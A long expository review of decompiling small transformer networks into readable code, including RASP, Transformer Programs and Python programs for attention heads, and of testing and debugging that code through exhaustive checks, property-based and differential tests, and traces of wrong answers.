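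Another network tracks brackets nested at most four deep. Its program needs to compare counts, but `aggregate` only gives shares. It gets around this by using the start marker, which occurs exactly once, as a unit. An opening bracket is allowed when

$$\text{share}(\text{open}) - \text{share}(\text{close}) < 4 \cdot \text{share}(\text{start})$$

Each share is a count divided by the same length, so this holds exactly when fewer than four brackets are open.

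### Which transformers can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150 to study *length generalisation*, the ability to give correct answers on inputs longer than those used in training. Earlier theoretical work had conjectured that transformers generalise in this way on tasks that have a short RASP program. If so, the networks that generalise should be the ones that contain a short program to extract.

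For each task they kept the network that generalised best, and sometimes a few others for comparison. Besides the algorithmic tasks, they used *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as the nested brackets above.

| | Tasks with length generalisation | Of these, decompiled | Tasks without it | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
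| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which networks did not generalise to longer inputs were binary addition, copying with repeated tokens, and deciding whether the number of ones is even. In the five formal languages where a network generalised but couldn't be decompiled, the network depended on the original layer normalisation. One of these languages was brackets nested at most three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so the failure at three probably came from the particular network rather than the task.

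The link between length generalisation and decompilation is strong, but it has exceptions. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks, with different random seeds, for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. At least three networks could be decompiled even though they didn't generalise, and at least three others generalised but couldn't be decompiled. The programs were fairly stable across seeds. For example, the ten networks trained to find the most frequent character had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten decompiled to the same program.

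Huang and colleagues see the failures as evidence that networks that don't generalise contain no short program. That's plausible, but a failed search can't prove it. They acknowledge that their method could miss a short program where the layer-normalisation assumption doesn't hold.

Six networks were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly at lengths above 100. Three of them could be decompiled when the program had to match the network only up to length 50. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once constants replaced the layer normalisation. The three extracted programs don't reproduce the networks' behaviour on longer inputs, so they can't be used to explain the failures there. This is a problem for finding bugs, because a network that fails on long inputs tends to yield either no program or one that doesn't show the failure.

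Each of these networks had at most four layers and did one task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a short RASP program, but suggest parts of one might be.

### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) wrote Python programs to imitate the attention heads of GPT-2 small (144 heads), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672). They also included BERT, an older model whose heads can use text both before and after a given word.

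Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the programs. For each head, Hayes and colleagues recorded which tokens attended to which in a sample of simple children's stories. They put a summary of the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights into a prompt and asked for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the head's full attention pattern. They then showed the model its best and worst results and let it revise the function once. The library of 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150.

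To score a program, they compared its pattern $\hat{A}$ with the head's real pattern $A$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head gives one token 0.8 of its attention and another 0.2, while the program gives all its attention to the first. The overlap is then 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67%. An overlap of 67% therefore means that the program puts a fifth of the attention on the wrong tokens.

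With the best program in the library for each head, the mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT's heads were harder to imitate. An appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%. It also describes the matches for Llama-3B as generally moderate and those for GPT-2 as better, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. These discrepancies make the exact figures, and the apparent improvement with model size, somewhat uncertain.

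For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The program written for the head itself had a mean overlap of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. It seems that Claude was often poor at explaining the head it was given, but that the library as a whole contained many generally useful patterns.

Many attention heads attend mainly to the first token. Hayes and colleagues found that programs with this pattern fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, especially in the early layers. The programs easily beat the random and uniform attention baselines, but a baseline that always attends to the first token would have been a harder test.

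### Replacing heads with programs

A high overlap doesn't show that the program captures what matters to the rest of the model. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the language models with programs in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured the change in *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With 25% of the heads replaced, the average increase was as low as 16%.

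To interpret this number, we need to compare it with the result of giving the same heads something worse than their best program. Hayes and colleagues tried two alternatives: programs from the wrong category, and *ablation*, which means removing or zeroing a component to see whether behaviour changes. The wrong programs raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before even a tenth of the heads had been replaced. Zeroing the heads did less damage, which makes it the more demanding comparison. The wrong programs probably did more damage because they feed misleading information to later layers.

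In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the best-fitting programs beat zeroing the heads at every replacement level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no visible difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads to be replaced are mostly *attention sinks*, which direct their attention to the first token and contribute little. Replacing such a head with a good program and deleting it both preserve the model's behaviour.

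The same problem affects the results on six question-answering benchmarks. Replacing 30–40% of the heads with programs didn't significantly reduce accuracy, but removing the heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs capture something the models use.

Even a perfect program of this kind would describe only half of what a head does. Leaving out some details, the head's output at position $i$ is

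$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector in the stream at position $j$, and $V$ holds the weights that determine what the head copies from it. The Python program supplies only $A_{ij}$. The values $Vx_j$ still come from the network's own weights, and the MLPs are untouched. With a debugger, a programmer could see which earlier words the program attends to, but not what information the head takes from them or how later layers use it.

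The programs also work directly from the sentence, whereas a real head reads the stream, which contains the results of earlier layers. A mistake in an earlier layer may therefore change the real head's attention but won't change the program's. So stepping through a collection of these programs wouldn't show how an error spreads from layer to layer.

### Training a network to decompile Tracr's output

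A different idea is to train one network to translate another network's weights into code. Training requires many pairs of weights and correct programs, which don't exist for ordinary networks. But Tracr, the compiler from Lindner and colleagues, can produce any number of these pairs from RASP programs. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, worked on reversing the compiler in this way.

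Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one into a transformer. They then trained another transformer to read the weights one matrix at a time and write RASP code. On 1,000 new programs, 91% of its outputs compiled, and 73% were functionally equivalent to the original program, including 26% that matched it exactly. One of the equivalent programs used a different function from the original to handle negative numbers, but the function only received counts, which can't be negative.

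The 73% may partly reflect the choice of programs, because many of the random programs behaved alike and common behaviours may be easier to recover. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the training data, about 60% behaved identically to at least one other on 1,000 test inputs.

The more serious problem is that most of Tracr's weights are zero, whereas ordinary training produces dense weights with no obvious structure. A decompiler trained only on Tracr's output can learn to rely on the compiler's regular layout, which ordinary networks don't have. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge this and add that their decompiler has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

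A fairer test would hide the compiler's layout. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes converting Tracr networks into ones whose weights have the same distribution as trained weights. Researchers could use these networks to check whether a decompiler depends on that layout.

### Language models as decompilers

General-purpose language models can now decompile some small networks without special training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a network that plays a simple version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the network's 20,486 weights directly instead of training it.

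Two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, separately translated the network's weights into Python. They had the game's rules and source code and could analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to the code, two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Both models also decompiled the network when told nothing about the game.

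The method also preserved mistakes. Goworek and colleagues had the same two models decompile three weaker Breakout networks, including one with an average score of about 1, and the programs again matched the networks in every state tested. A program that reproduces a network's mistakes is more useful for finding bugs than one that matches only where the network is right.

But these networks are much more like Tracr's output than like trained networks. Only 815 of the weights in Astra's network, or 4%, are nonzero, and many of its units work as on-off switches. A Breakout network trained in the usual way has almost no zeros, and its weights typically have a magnitude of about 0.08. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast for transformers that language models had written for language tasks. 99% of those transformers' weights were exactly zero, and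 most of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games not used in the original experiments and asked Astra to work out from the weights what each network did. One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. In all three attempts, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In another game, it correctly described an object that moves down the board through moving hazards towards a target, but missed that the target was firing the hazards.

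The likely reason is that the first layer's weights are tied to squares on the board, so they show where things appear, while the rules of the game are spread across the rest of the network. This test was also harder than the decompilation test because Astra had only the printed weights and could not use Python. Astra also had to write a description rather than a program, so the test doesn't show how well a language model with analysis tools could decompile a trained network.

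## What do tests of extracted code find that accuracy scores miss?

An accuracy score summarizes many tests. It is the share of outputs that are right when the network, or the program extracted from it, runs on a sample of inputs. The score can mislead because it may give credit for partly right answers, and because the sample may leave out inputs that produce wrong outputs.

Lee and colleagues looked for both problems in Transformer Programs. They used the seven tasks from the original benchmark and two addition tasks from *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a replication by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues. For each task they tried 48 configurations, with one to four layers, 2 to 16 attention heads per layer and 2 to 8 MLPs per layer. With five random seeds per configuration, this gave 2,160 models.

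### Credit for partly right answers

The original experiments reported the share of individual tokens that were correct. Lee and colleagues also report the share of complete answers that were correct, which is far lower on the harder tasks. Their best baseline model for frequency ranking got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.12% and 2.73%. Adding hints, letters that mark each digit's place, raised them to 91.52% and 39.66%. On the easier tasks, the two measures are nearly equal, as in reversal (99.96% and 99.79%).

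A program can get a high token score for a wrong sum. Given 19 + 22, one of the later addition programs returned 31 instead of 41, so it got one of the two digits right. The output has as many tokens as the input, so three filler tokens follow the answer, and the usual scoring counts them too. If the program also gets the filler right, four of the five tokens are correct and it scores 80%.

These figures are for the best model on each task, and other seeds often did worse. For addition, three of the five seeds produced no fully correct answers.

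### Two programs with perfect scores

The best baseline models for histogram and sorting scored 100% on both measures, but both programs fail on short, simple inputs. In earlier work, Friedman and colleagues also reported 100% for histogram, and Oosterlaar and colleagues got 100% even with the smallest configuration they tried, concluding that the task was especially easy to learn.

The histogram program has the bug that the cap in `count_at` imitated. Given seven 4s, the program returns 6 at every position instead of 7. A solver found this input, and running the Python confirmed the wrong answer. The program cannot output 7 because its labels come from the answers in the training data, and no training example contained seven copies of a token.

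This isn't surprising, because a training set of 16,000 lists drawn uniformly at random from the domain would have about a three in four chance of containing none of the six lists of seven identical tokens.

The sorting program fails on six 3s. It returns `1 3 3 3 3 3`, which contains a number that wasn't in the input.

To find out how common such failures were, Lee and colleagues ran an *exhaustive test*, trying a second histogram network, with the same layout and a different seed, on every list in the domain. The network got 42 lists wrong. Six of them were the lists with seven identical tokens, and in the other 36 some token appeared six times. The label 6 was available, so a missing label can't explain those 36. Each symbol appears six times in exactly 36 lists, so perhaps the network failed to report six copies of one particular symbol but did so correctly for the other five symbols.

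### How many random tests would be enough?

The second network was right on 99.987% of the domain. Suppose a tester draws 2,000 lists, the size of Friedman and colleagues' test sets, with every list in the domain equally likely. The chance of missing all 42 failing lists is

$$\left(1 - \frac{42}{335{,}922}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.78$$

So about 78% of such test sets would give this network a perfect score. The calculation assumes uniform draws. Test sets with a larger share of short lists would miss the failures more often, because every failing list has six or seven tokens.

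If 2,000 uniform tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. On this domain, about 500 lists could still fail. The tester would need about 24,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the 42 failing lists, and running all 335,922 would be simpler.

Exhaustive tests are also practical for several of the other tasks. There are 32,768 strings of fifteen brackets of one type, and 12,100 ways to write a sum of two numbers with one or two digits each, if leading zeros are allowed. With two types of bracket, there are about a billion strings of fifteen, so testing them all is much less practical.

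### Training on the failures

Lee and colleagues then changed the training data for histogram so that 45% of the examples were lists with high counts. Most of these lists repeated a single token throughout, and in the rest one token filled at least half the list. The researchers retrained the whole network with five seeds, and all five hard models gave the right answer on all 335,922 lists.

The same method made sorting worse. With ordinary training data, the five sorting networks each failed on 4 to 20 of the 19,530 possible lists. After retraining with extra high-count lists, all five correctly sorted lists of six identical tokens, but each failed on 33 to 76 lists in total. A tester who reran only the original failures would have called the repair a success. Lee and colleagues suspected that the repeated difficult examples had displaced other lists from the training data.

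After about 30 retraining runs with various mixtures, one sorting network passed every list. Another seed trained on the same mixture failed on 68 lists. The one success is therefore not good evidence that the recipe works. Picking the best of many runs would also make a sampled score less trustworthy, but it doesn't weaken this network's result, because the test covered every list in the domain.

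*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes a similar use of counterexamples for networks that learn relations on graphs. Training on counterexamples raised the number of exactly correct networks from five to eight out of ten for reversing a graph's edges, and from two to five out of ten for making every edge run both ways. With ten runs in each group, these gains could partly be luck.

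The table gives the best results after all of Lee and colleagues' training experiments, along with what their checks found.

| Task | Correct tokens | Correct complete answers | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | No failures on any list of 1–7 tokens |
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% | No failures on any list of 1–6 tokens |
| Double histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | No failures on lists of 1–7 tokens |
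| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | First failure at three tokens |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89% | 98.60% | Failure at 15 brackets, the training length |
| Dyck-2 | 99.54% | 96.50% | Failure at 15 brackets, the training length |
| Addition with hints | 97.84% | 84.22% | Failure on a one-digit plus a two-digit number |
| Addition | 94.09% | 76.30% | First failure on two one-digit numbers |
| Frequency ranking | 86.18% | 57.60% | First failure at two tokens |

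For the six tasks that scored below 100%, the sampled tests had already shown failures. The checks are still useful there because they can find short failing inputs, which are easier to study. For example, the reversal program turns `3 1 3` into `3 3 3`.

Some rows need qualifying. The check didn't cover lists of eight tokens, which the double histogram network also trained on. The frequency-ranking scores come from a soft model tested on a set with extra ties, while the failures come from the Python program. That program fails on a two-token list, a length not used in retraining, but it also fails on some seven-token lists.

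The addition result is especially poor for such a small task. Without leading zeros there are only 10,000 possible sums, and the training recipe specified 50,000 examples, with repeats allowed. Most of the test sums had therefore probably appeared in training, but the model still got nearly a quarter of them wrong.

### Where the right answer comes from

Each of these tests needs a known right answer to compare with. A *test oracle* is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, and the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of getting a reliable one. This is hardly a problem for counting and sorting, since a few lines of ordinary Python give the right answer for any list.

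The oracle must be independent of what it checks. Lee and colleagues define the histogram answer as the true count, so 7 is correct even though no training example contained it. A tester who assumed the training labels were the only possible answers would have ruled out 7. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, review 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and sort them by where their authority comes from. They point out that an oracle derived from the existing code treats whatever the code currently does as correct. It can catch later changes but not a bug that is already there.

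In ordinary software, testers can often look up what the code is supposed to do. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) examined 2,622 tests that a language model had written for existing software, and found that documentation stated the tested property in 78% of cases. Extracted code has no documentation unless someone adds it, so testers have to derive the specification from knowledge of the task. Nobody has an independent account of which words an attention head in GPT-2 should attend to, so a tester can check whether a program matches the head but not whether the head is right.

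### Testing properties instead of answers

A tester who doesn't know the exact answer may still know a property that every right answer must have. In *property-based testing*, the tester declares that property and a domain of inputs, and a tool generates inputs in search of a counterexample (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Property-Based Testing*).

In a histogram, reordering the input must reorder the output in the same way. Since `a b a` gives `2 1 2`, `a a b` must give `2 2 1`. This is a good test for Transformer Programs, whose heads often use a token's position when they shouldn't. But it can't catch the failure on seven 4s, because every reordering of seven 4s is the same list.

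Checking a different property does reveal the error. In a correct histogram, the number of positions labelled 6 must be a multiple of six, since each token that occurs six times accounts for six of them. The faulty program labels seven positions with a 6, so the tester can see that it is wrong without working out the right answer.

A property can also be too weak. For frequency ranking, the property that Lee and colleagues' solver checked requires each distinct token to appear once, with counts that never increase. It allows ties in any order, so a program that broke every tie wrongly would pass. The property for the bracket tasks is stricter and requires that once a prefix is invalid, every longer prefix is also labelled invalid. The Dyck-2 program breaks this rule on one input, where it correctly reports a mismatched bracket, then labels the string valid so far at the next position.

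In ordinary code, property-based tests usually find faults quickly. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, inserted small faults, called *mutations*, into 40 Python projects. On average, each property-based test found about 50 times as many mutations as a unit test, and 76% of the mutations found were caught within the first 20 inputs. In contrast, it would take about 8,000 uniform random inputs, on average, to make the second histogram network fail once. Failures may be similarly rare in other networks chosen for their perfect scores, because any faults that random inputs readily trigger would have lowered the score.

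How the tester generates inputs matters more than which testing tool they use. If a generator fills one list in four with a single repeated token, and all lengths from one to seven are equally likely, it will produce a list of seven identical tokens about once in every 28 lists.

### Testing the program against the network

*Differential testing* gives the same inputs to two systems that should agree and looks for mismatches. For extracted code, the natural pair is the program and the network, so measuring match accuracy is a differential test. This avoids the oracle problem, since nobody needs to know the right answer. But it tests only whether the extraction was faithful, and a faithful program has the network's bugs. If the histogram network and its program both return 6 for seven 4s, the test passes even though the correct count is 7. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis*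 (2020) notes that comparing several database systems likewise can't reveal a bug they all share.

Mismatches can still help find bugs in the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) showed this with a method that extracts a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a string and then accepts or rejects it. The method repeatedly proposes an automaton and compares it with a simplified map of the network's hidden states. When the two disagree about a string, the method runs the network on that string. If the automaton was wrong, the string becomes a counterexample that improves the next automaton. Otherwise, the method refines the map.

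One of their networks, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted `25.net` as an address, although it has no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no counterexamples other than one supplied at the start.

The extraction failed. The last automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. It was still useful because the method checked each string on the network before reporting it. A person then had to act as the oracle and recognise that `25.net` isn't an email address.

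### Coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests execute. Coverage is easy to measure once there is code, but it would have been misleading for the histogram program. The function that matches tokens has one branch for each symbol. A list of seven 4s uses the same branch for 4 as any list with a single 4, so a few short lists can execute every line of this function without revealing the bug.

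*Teralizer* (2025) gives a similar example from ordinary code. A test that the absolute value of 0 is 0 still passes if someone changes the condition `x >= 0` to `x = 0`, and trying hundreds of inputs on the same path wouldn't change the coverage. *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) points out that coverage also doesn't measure whether tests check outputs properly.

*Mutation testing* is a more direct measure. The tester inserts small faults, as Ravi and Coblenz did, and sees how many the tests catch. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, uses it because higher coverage doesn't always mean tests find more bugs. For a correct histogram program, one obvious mutation is to add the cap from `count_at`. If a set of random lists misses it, as most sets of 2,000 would, the set is too weak.

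Transformer Programs also allow a better kind of coverage, because each variable has a short list of possible values and the tester can record which ones occur during testing. If a count of 7 never came up, the tester would see the gap before anyone knew of a bug.

### What readable code adds

Most of these tests don't require readable code. The exhaustive checks on the retrained networks used only inputs and outputs, and the test that reorders a histogram's input works just as well on a network. *Intramorphic Testing* (Rigger and Su, 2022) classes differential testing and tests that compare related runs as black-box methods, which need no access to a system's internals.

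Readable code can suggest what to test. The histogram program's table of classifier weights has columns for the answers 1 to 6, and a reader who knows that lists can contain seven tokens might notice that 7 is missing. The network has the same six outputs, though, so inspecting its labels could reveal this too.

Code also helps to explain a failure once a test has found it. In the histogram program, the count was right but the label was missing. A trace of the frequency-ranking program also showed correct counts leading to a wrong answer. It's less clear that such explanations led to better repairs. All 42 failing lists had high counts, which was already a reason to add more lists like them. Adding them also fixed the 36 failures that the missing label didn't explain. For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues added examples with ties because of an earlier error analysis, before they read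 the code.

The clearest advantage is that a tester can check parts of a program separately. In the binary adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted, each of the two formulas depends on just three bits, so the tester has only eight combinations to check. If both formulas are right for all eight and the carry starts at 0, the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly, not just ten-bit ones. This applies only to the program, because small errors in the network's hidden state could build up over a long input.

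This works because we know what a carry should be. But each frequency-ranking program has 96 attention heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of code, and there is no specification of what any of those parts should compute. Oosterlaar and colleagues found the logic of even a sorting program of about 300 lines hard to follow.

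## What does a debugger show about a wrong answer?

A failed test supplies an input and a wrong output. With a debugger, a programmer can follow that input through the code to find where the wrong output comes from. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), which describes training language models to imitate a debugger, lists actions besides setting breakpoints, such as stepping into or over a function call. At each pause, the programmer can read and change the program's variables.

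### Stepping through a network

In the Python code for a Transformer Program, each attention head is a select statement followed by an aggregate statement, and the program applies each MLP's lookup table at every position. Stepping over these statements in a debugger runs the network one component at a time, and each component adds a variable that holds one value per position. Friedman and colleagues chose this layout to suit a standard Python debugger. Where possible, their script replaces integer codes with readable symbols such as `a`.

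For the input `a1b2b2a`, a debugger would show these values in the letters-and-numbers program:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `attn_1_outputs` | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| `attn_2_outputs` | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

To see where the final 1 comes from, the programmer can step into the second head's matching function for position 7. The function accepts only position 2, where `attn_1_outputs` is `a`.

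### A session on a sorting program

Friedman and colleagues tried the debugger in Visual Studio Code, a programming editor, on a sorting program of about 300 lines. The program had two layers with four heads each and was more than 99% accurate. Stepping through a test example, they found a *circuit*, a group of components that work together. A head in layer two reads the output of a head in layer one, and together they carry an early token to later positions and a late token to earlier positions.

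Friedman and colleagues understood another head just by reading its code. At positions 1 and 2 the head searches the list for a 1, and at positions 3 to 6 it searches for a 4. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 near the start, and finding a 4 makes it more likely to output 4 further along. The program combines many such rules of thumb. The researchers suggest reading programs for complex tasks as collections of features that can be understood separately, rather than as single algorithms.

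The paper's abstract reports using code-analysis tools to debug model errors, but none of the paper's worked examples traces a wrong answer to its cause. The sorting session explains how part of a program works. The closest example to a trace of one answer comes from a program that classifies questions by topic. Its input is a question that starts with "how many people". The word "world" later in the question favours the topic "location", but the attention heads push the score towards "number". One of those heads copies a code from the start of the question that stands for a group of words including "how", "when" and "date".

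### A wrong answer in frequency ranking

Lee and colleagues trace wrong answers. Their frequency-ranking example, in which the program should list tokens from most to least common, is harder to explain than the missing label in the histogram program. In `[1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4]`, 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once, so the correct output is `[4, 3, 1]`, but the program returns `[4, 4, 1]`.

The error is in the second answer, so the trace follows the values at position 2. One of the heads there does the following, with clearer names than in the original code:

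```python
def matches(position, token):
    if position in {1, 2}:
        return token == "4"
    # branches for the other positions

pattern = select(tokens, positions, matches)
count_of_4 = aggregate_sum(pattern, ones)
```

At positions 1 and 2, `count_of_4` is 4, which is correct. The program then multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer and adds the results to the answers' scores. Lee and colleagues separated this contribution from all the others:

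| Contribution to the score at position 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Final total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the correct answer, 3, scores about 0.1 higher than 4. The count lowers both scores, but it lowers the score for 3 much more, so 4 ends up about 7 higher.

This may happen because positions 1 and 2 share a branch in the code, so they get the same count, and the classifier uses the same weights at every position. The count therefore favours 4 over 3 by about 7.1 points in both places. That helps with the first answer, which should be 4. To get the second answer right, the other variables would have to outweigh the count, but they favour 3 by only 0.1.

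The trace does not show that 3 would have won without the count. In the full list of scores, 3 is third, behind 1 with 10.887, and the breakdown doesn't give the count's effect on the score for 1. Lee and colleagues also warn that separating out a score term is not an ablation, because later components may use the same count. With a debugger, the programmer could pause after the count, change it to 0 and let the program continue, so that the new scores would include any effects through later components.

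In `count_at`, a debugger leads to a return statement that is plainly wrong. In this case, though, the head counts correctly and the program adds up the scores correctly, but the learned weights produce the wrong total. It's hard to call any one weight a bug, because nobody has specified what its value should be and it may help on other inputs.

### After retraining

Lee and colleagues traced the same input through a program trained with more ties, and it returned `[4, 1, 1]`. At position 2, a head correctly counts two 3s, but this count lowers the score for 3 by 8.129. The other contributions give 3 a higher score than 1, 17.165 to 11.629, but adding the count puts 1 ahead, 13.771 to 9.036.

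Retraining changed the error on this input without removing it. The retrained program almost repeated the old error, since 4 scored 13.766, only 0.005 below the top score. This input contains no ties, so the extra examples weren't aimed at it. The two programs also differ in random seed, amount of training data and variable size, so it is impossible to say what changed the error.

A correct answer can have a surprising explanation too. Given seven 4s, the retrained histogram program correctly counts seven and answers 7, but the count is not the reason for the answer. It adds 8.769 to the score for 6 and subtracts 7.019 from the score for 7. The program answers 7 because another head adds up the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and this sum favours 7 by a wide margin.

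### How much a trace explains

Each frequency-ranking trace above points to one head in a program with more than 2,000 lines and 96 components. Lee and colleagues explained these particular answers but did not recover either program's full ranking algorithm.

Reading the 96 components one by one would not be enough, because later components build on earlier ones. In the three-layer programs that Friedman and colleagues studied for their seven algorithmic tasks, 83% of the first-layer heads that copy a value copied a token from the input. In the third layer, 75% copied the output of an earlier head or MLP. To understand such a value, the programmer has to trace it back through earlier components, and a different input may take different branches.

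### Inspecting a network without extracting code

Researchers can also pause and change an ordinary network without extracting any code. They can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and replace some of them to see how the output changes. The Python library nnsight (version 0.8.4, November 2026) does this for any network built with PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks.

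A few lines of Python can run GPT-2 on the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", set the first layer's output to zero, save a later layer's output and record the final logits. This is much like pausing at a breakpoint, changing a variable and continuing. A related experiment, *activation patching*, copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, to test whether that activation carries the information that changes the answer.

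The saved layer output has 768 numbers for each of ten positions, or 7,680 in total. None of them has a label such as "count of 4s". If GPT-2 kept a count, the count might be spread across many of the 768 numbers, and researchers would need further experiments to find it. In the frequency-ranking program, the count is a variable with the value 4.

This approach has the advantage of running the real network, so nobody has to check whether extracted code matches it. Even tools for inspecting activations have had a similar problem. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that earlier versions of another popular library rebuilt every model inside the library, and any difference from the original could cause bugs. Version 3.0 wraps the original model instead.

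Huang and colleagues express the variables of D-RASP programs in terms of tokens and positions, so a variable might hold one number for each symbol in the alphabet. A debugger could then show, for example, that `a` makes up 0.6 of the string. It could not show the parts of the network that pruning had removed.

### What the variable names mean

`count_of_4` was originally named `num_attn_0_5_outputs`, which identifies the output of a particular numerical head in the first layer but doesn't indicate what the head counts. TransformerLens also names places in a network, such as `blocks.0.hook_in` for the input to the first layer.

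Even so, the names in a Transformer Program are more useful, because they show where each value goes. Searching the code for `num_attn_0_5_outputs` finds every statement that uses the count directly. In GPT-2, every later component reads from the whole stream, so there is no equivalent search.

Variable names can also mislead. In the first frequency-ranking program, `num_attn_0_5_outputs` counts 4s at fixed positions, but in the retrained program it counts occurrences of the current position's token. The programmer's notes on the first program would therefore be wrong for the second.

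The values a debugger shows can also be easy to misread. In one double histogram program, an MLP returns 4 if a token occurs once and 0 if it occurs more often. A debugger would show a list of 4s and 0s that look like counts but are arbitrary codes. In a bracket-matching program, the code 13 marks a closing bracket of the wrong type. The programmer has to look up what each code means in the function that produces it.

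More descriptive names might help, but someone has to choose them and they could be wrong. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, a test of recovered names with 40 participants, notes that names close to the originals don't necessarily make decompiled software easier to understand. A trained network has no original names to compare with. Labels for parts of a network can be wrong too. *nnterp* (2025) is a library that gives different models the same component names. It checks that its names point to the right parts, but warns that subtle errors may remain.

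### Repairing the fault

Once a debugger has located a fault, the obvious repair is to edit the code. For the frequency-ranking error, that would mean changing a classifier weight. At position 2, answer 3 needs just over 7.04 more points to beat answer 4. The count is 4, so raising the count's weight for answer 3 by just over 1.76 would be enough.

But position 1 has the same count and uses the same weight, so answer 3 would also gain 7 points there, where the right answer is 4. The edit would affect every other input where the head counts any 4s, so it might fix this list but break many others. The trace of one list can't show whether that would happen.

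This is the main reason to repair such faults through the training data. Retraining can adjust all the weights together, over many examples, without anyone working out their values. The diagnosis helps to choose the examples. For addition, Lee and colleagues changed how often numbers of each length appeared, so that 55% of the examples added two two-digit numbers. The share of completely correct answers rose from 2.73% to 58.48% without hints, and from 39.66% to 65.20% with hints. They also requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000, which may explain part of the improvement.

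More data can lower accuracy. In one set of frequency-ranking runs, increasing the ordinary examples from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered average token accuracy from 81.78% to 69.16%. Sometimes the fault is in the code that generates the data. Before training any addition networks, Lee and colleagues fixed a generator that treated each whole answer as a single token and allowed only one digit in the second number.

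Retraining also produces a new program, which may compute its answers differently. The programmer then has to test it again and, if it still fails, start a new trace.

Direct editing is more practical when the fault is confined to one part and the programmer knows what that part should do. In the letters-and-numbers program, for example, changing the stray branch for position 9 to match position 8 would fix the code, and making the same change to one row of the predicate matrix would fix the network.

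Friedman and colleagues set such parts by hand in their list-reversing network, but only as starting values for training. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether hand edits can repair a finished program.

Some classifier weights are also simple enough to write by hand. If the histogram program counts every symbol correctly, it can give each answer $c$ the score

$$\text{score}(c) = c\,n - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

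where $n$ is the count. The highest score always goes to $c = n$. With a count of 7, for example, answer 7 scores 24.5 and answer 6 scores 24. The programmer would add a label for 7, use $c$ as the weight on the count and $-c^2/2$ as the weight on `ones`, and set all the other weights to zero. The network's classifier could use the same weights.

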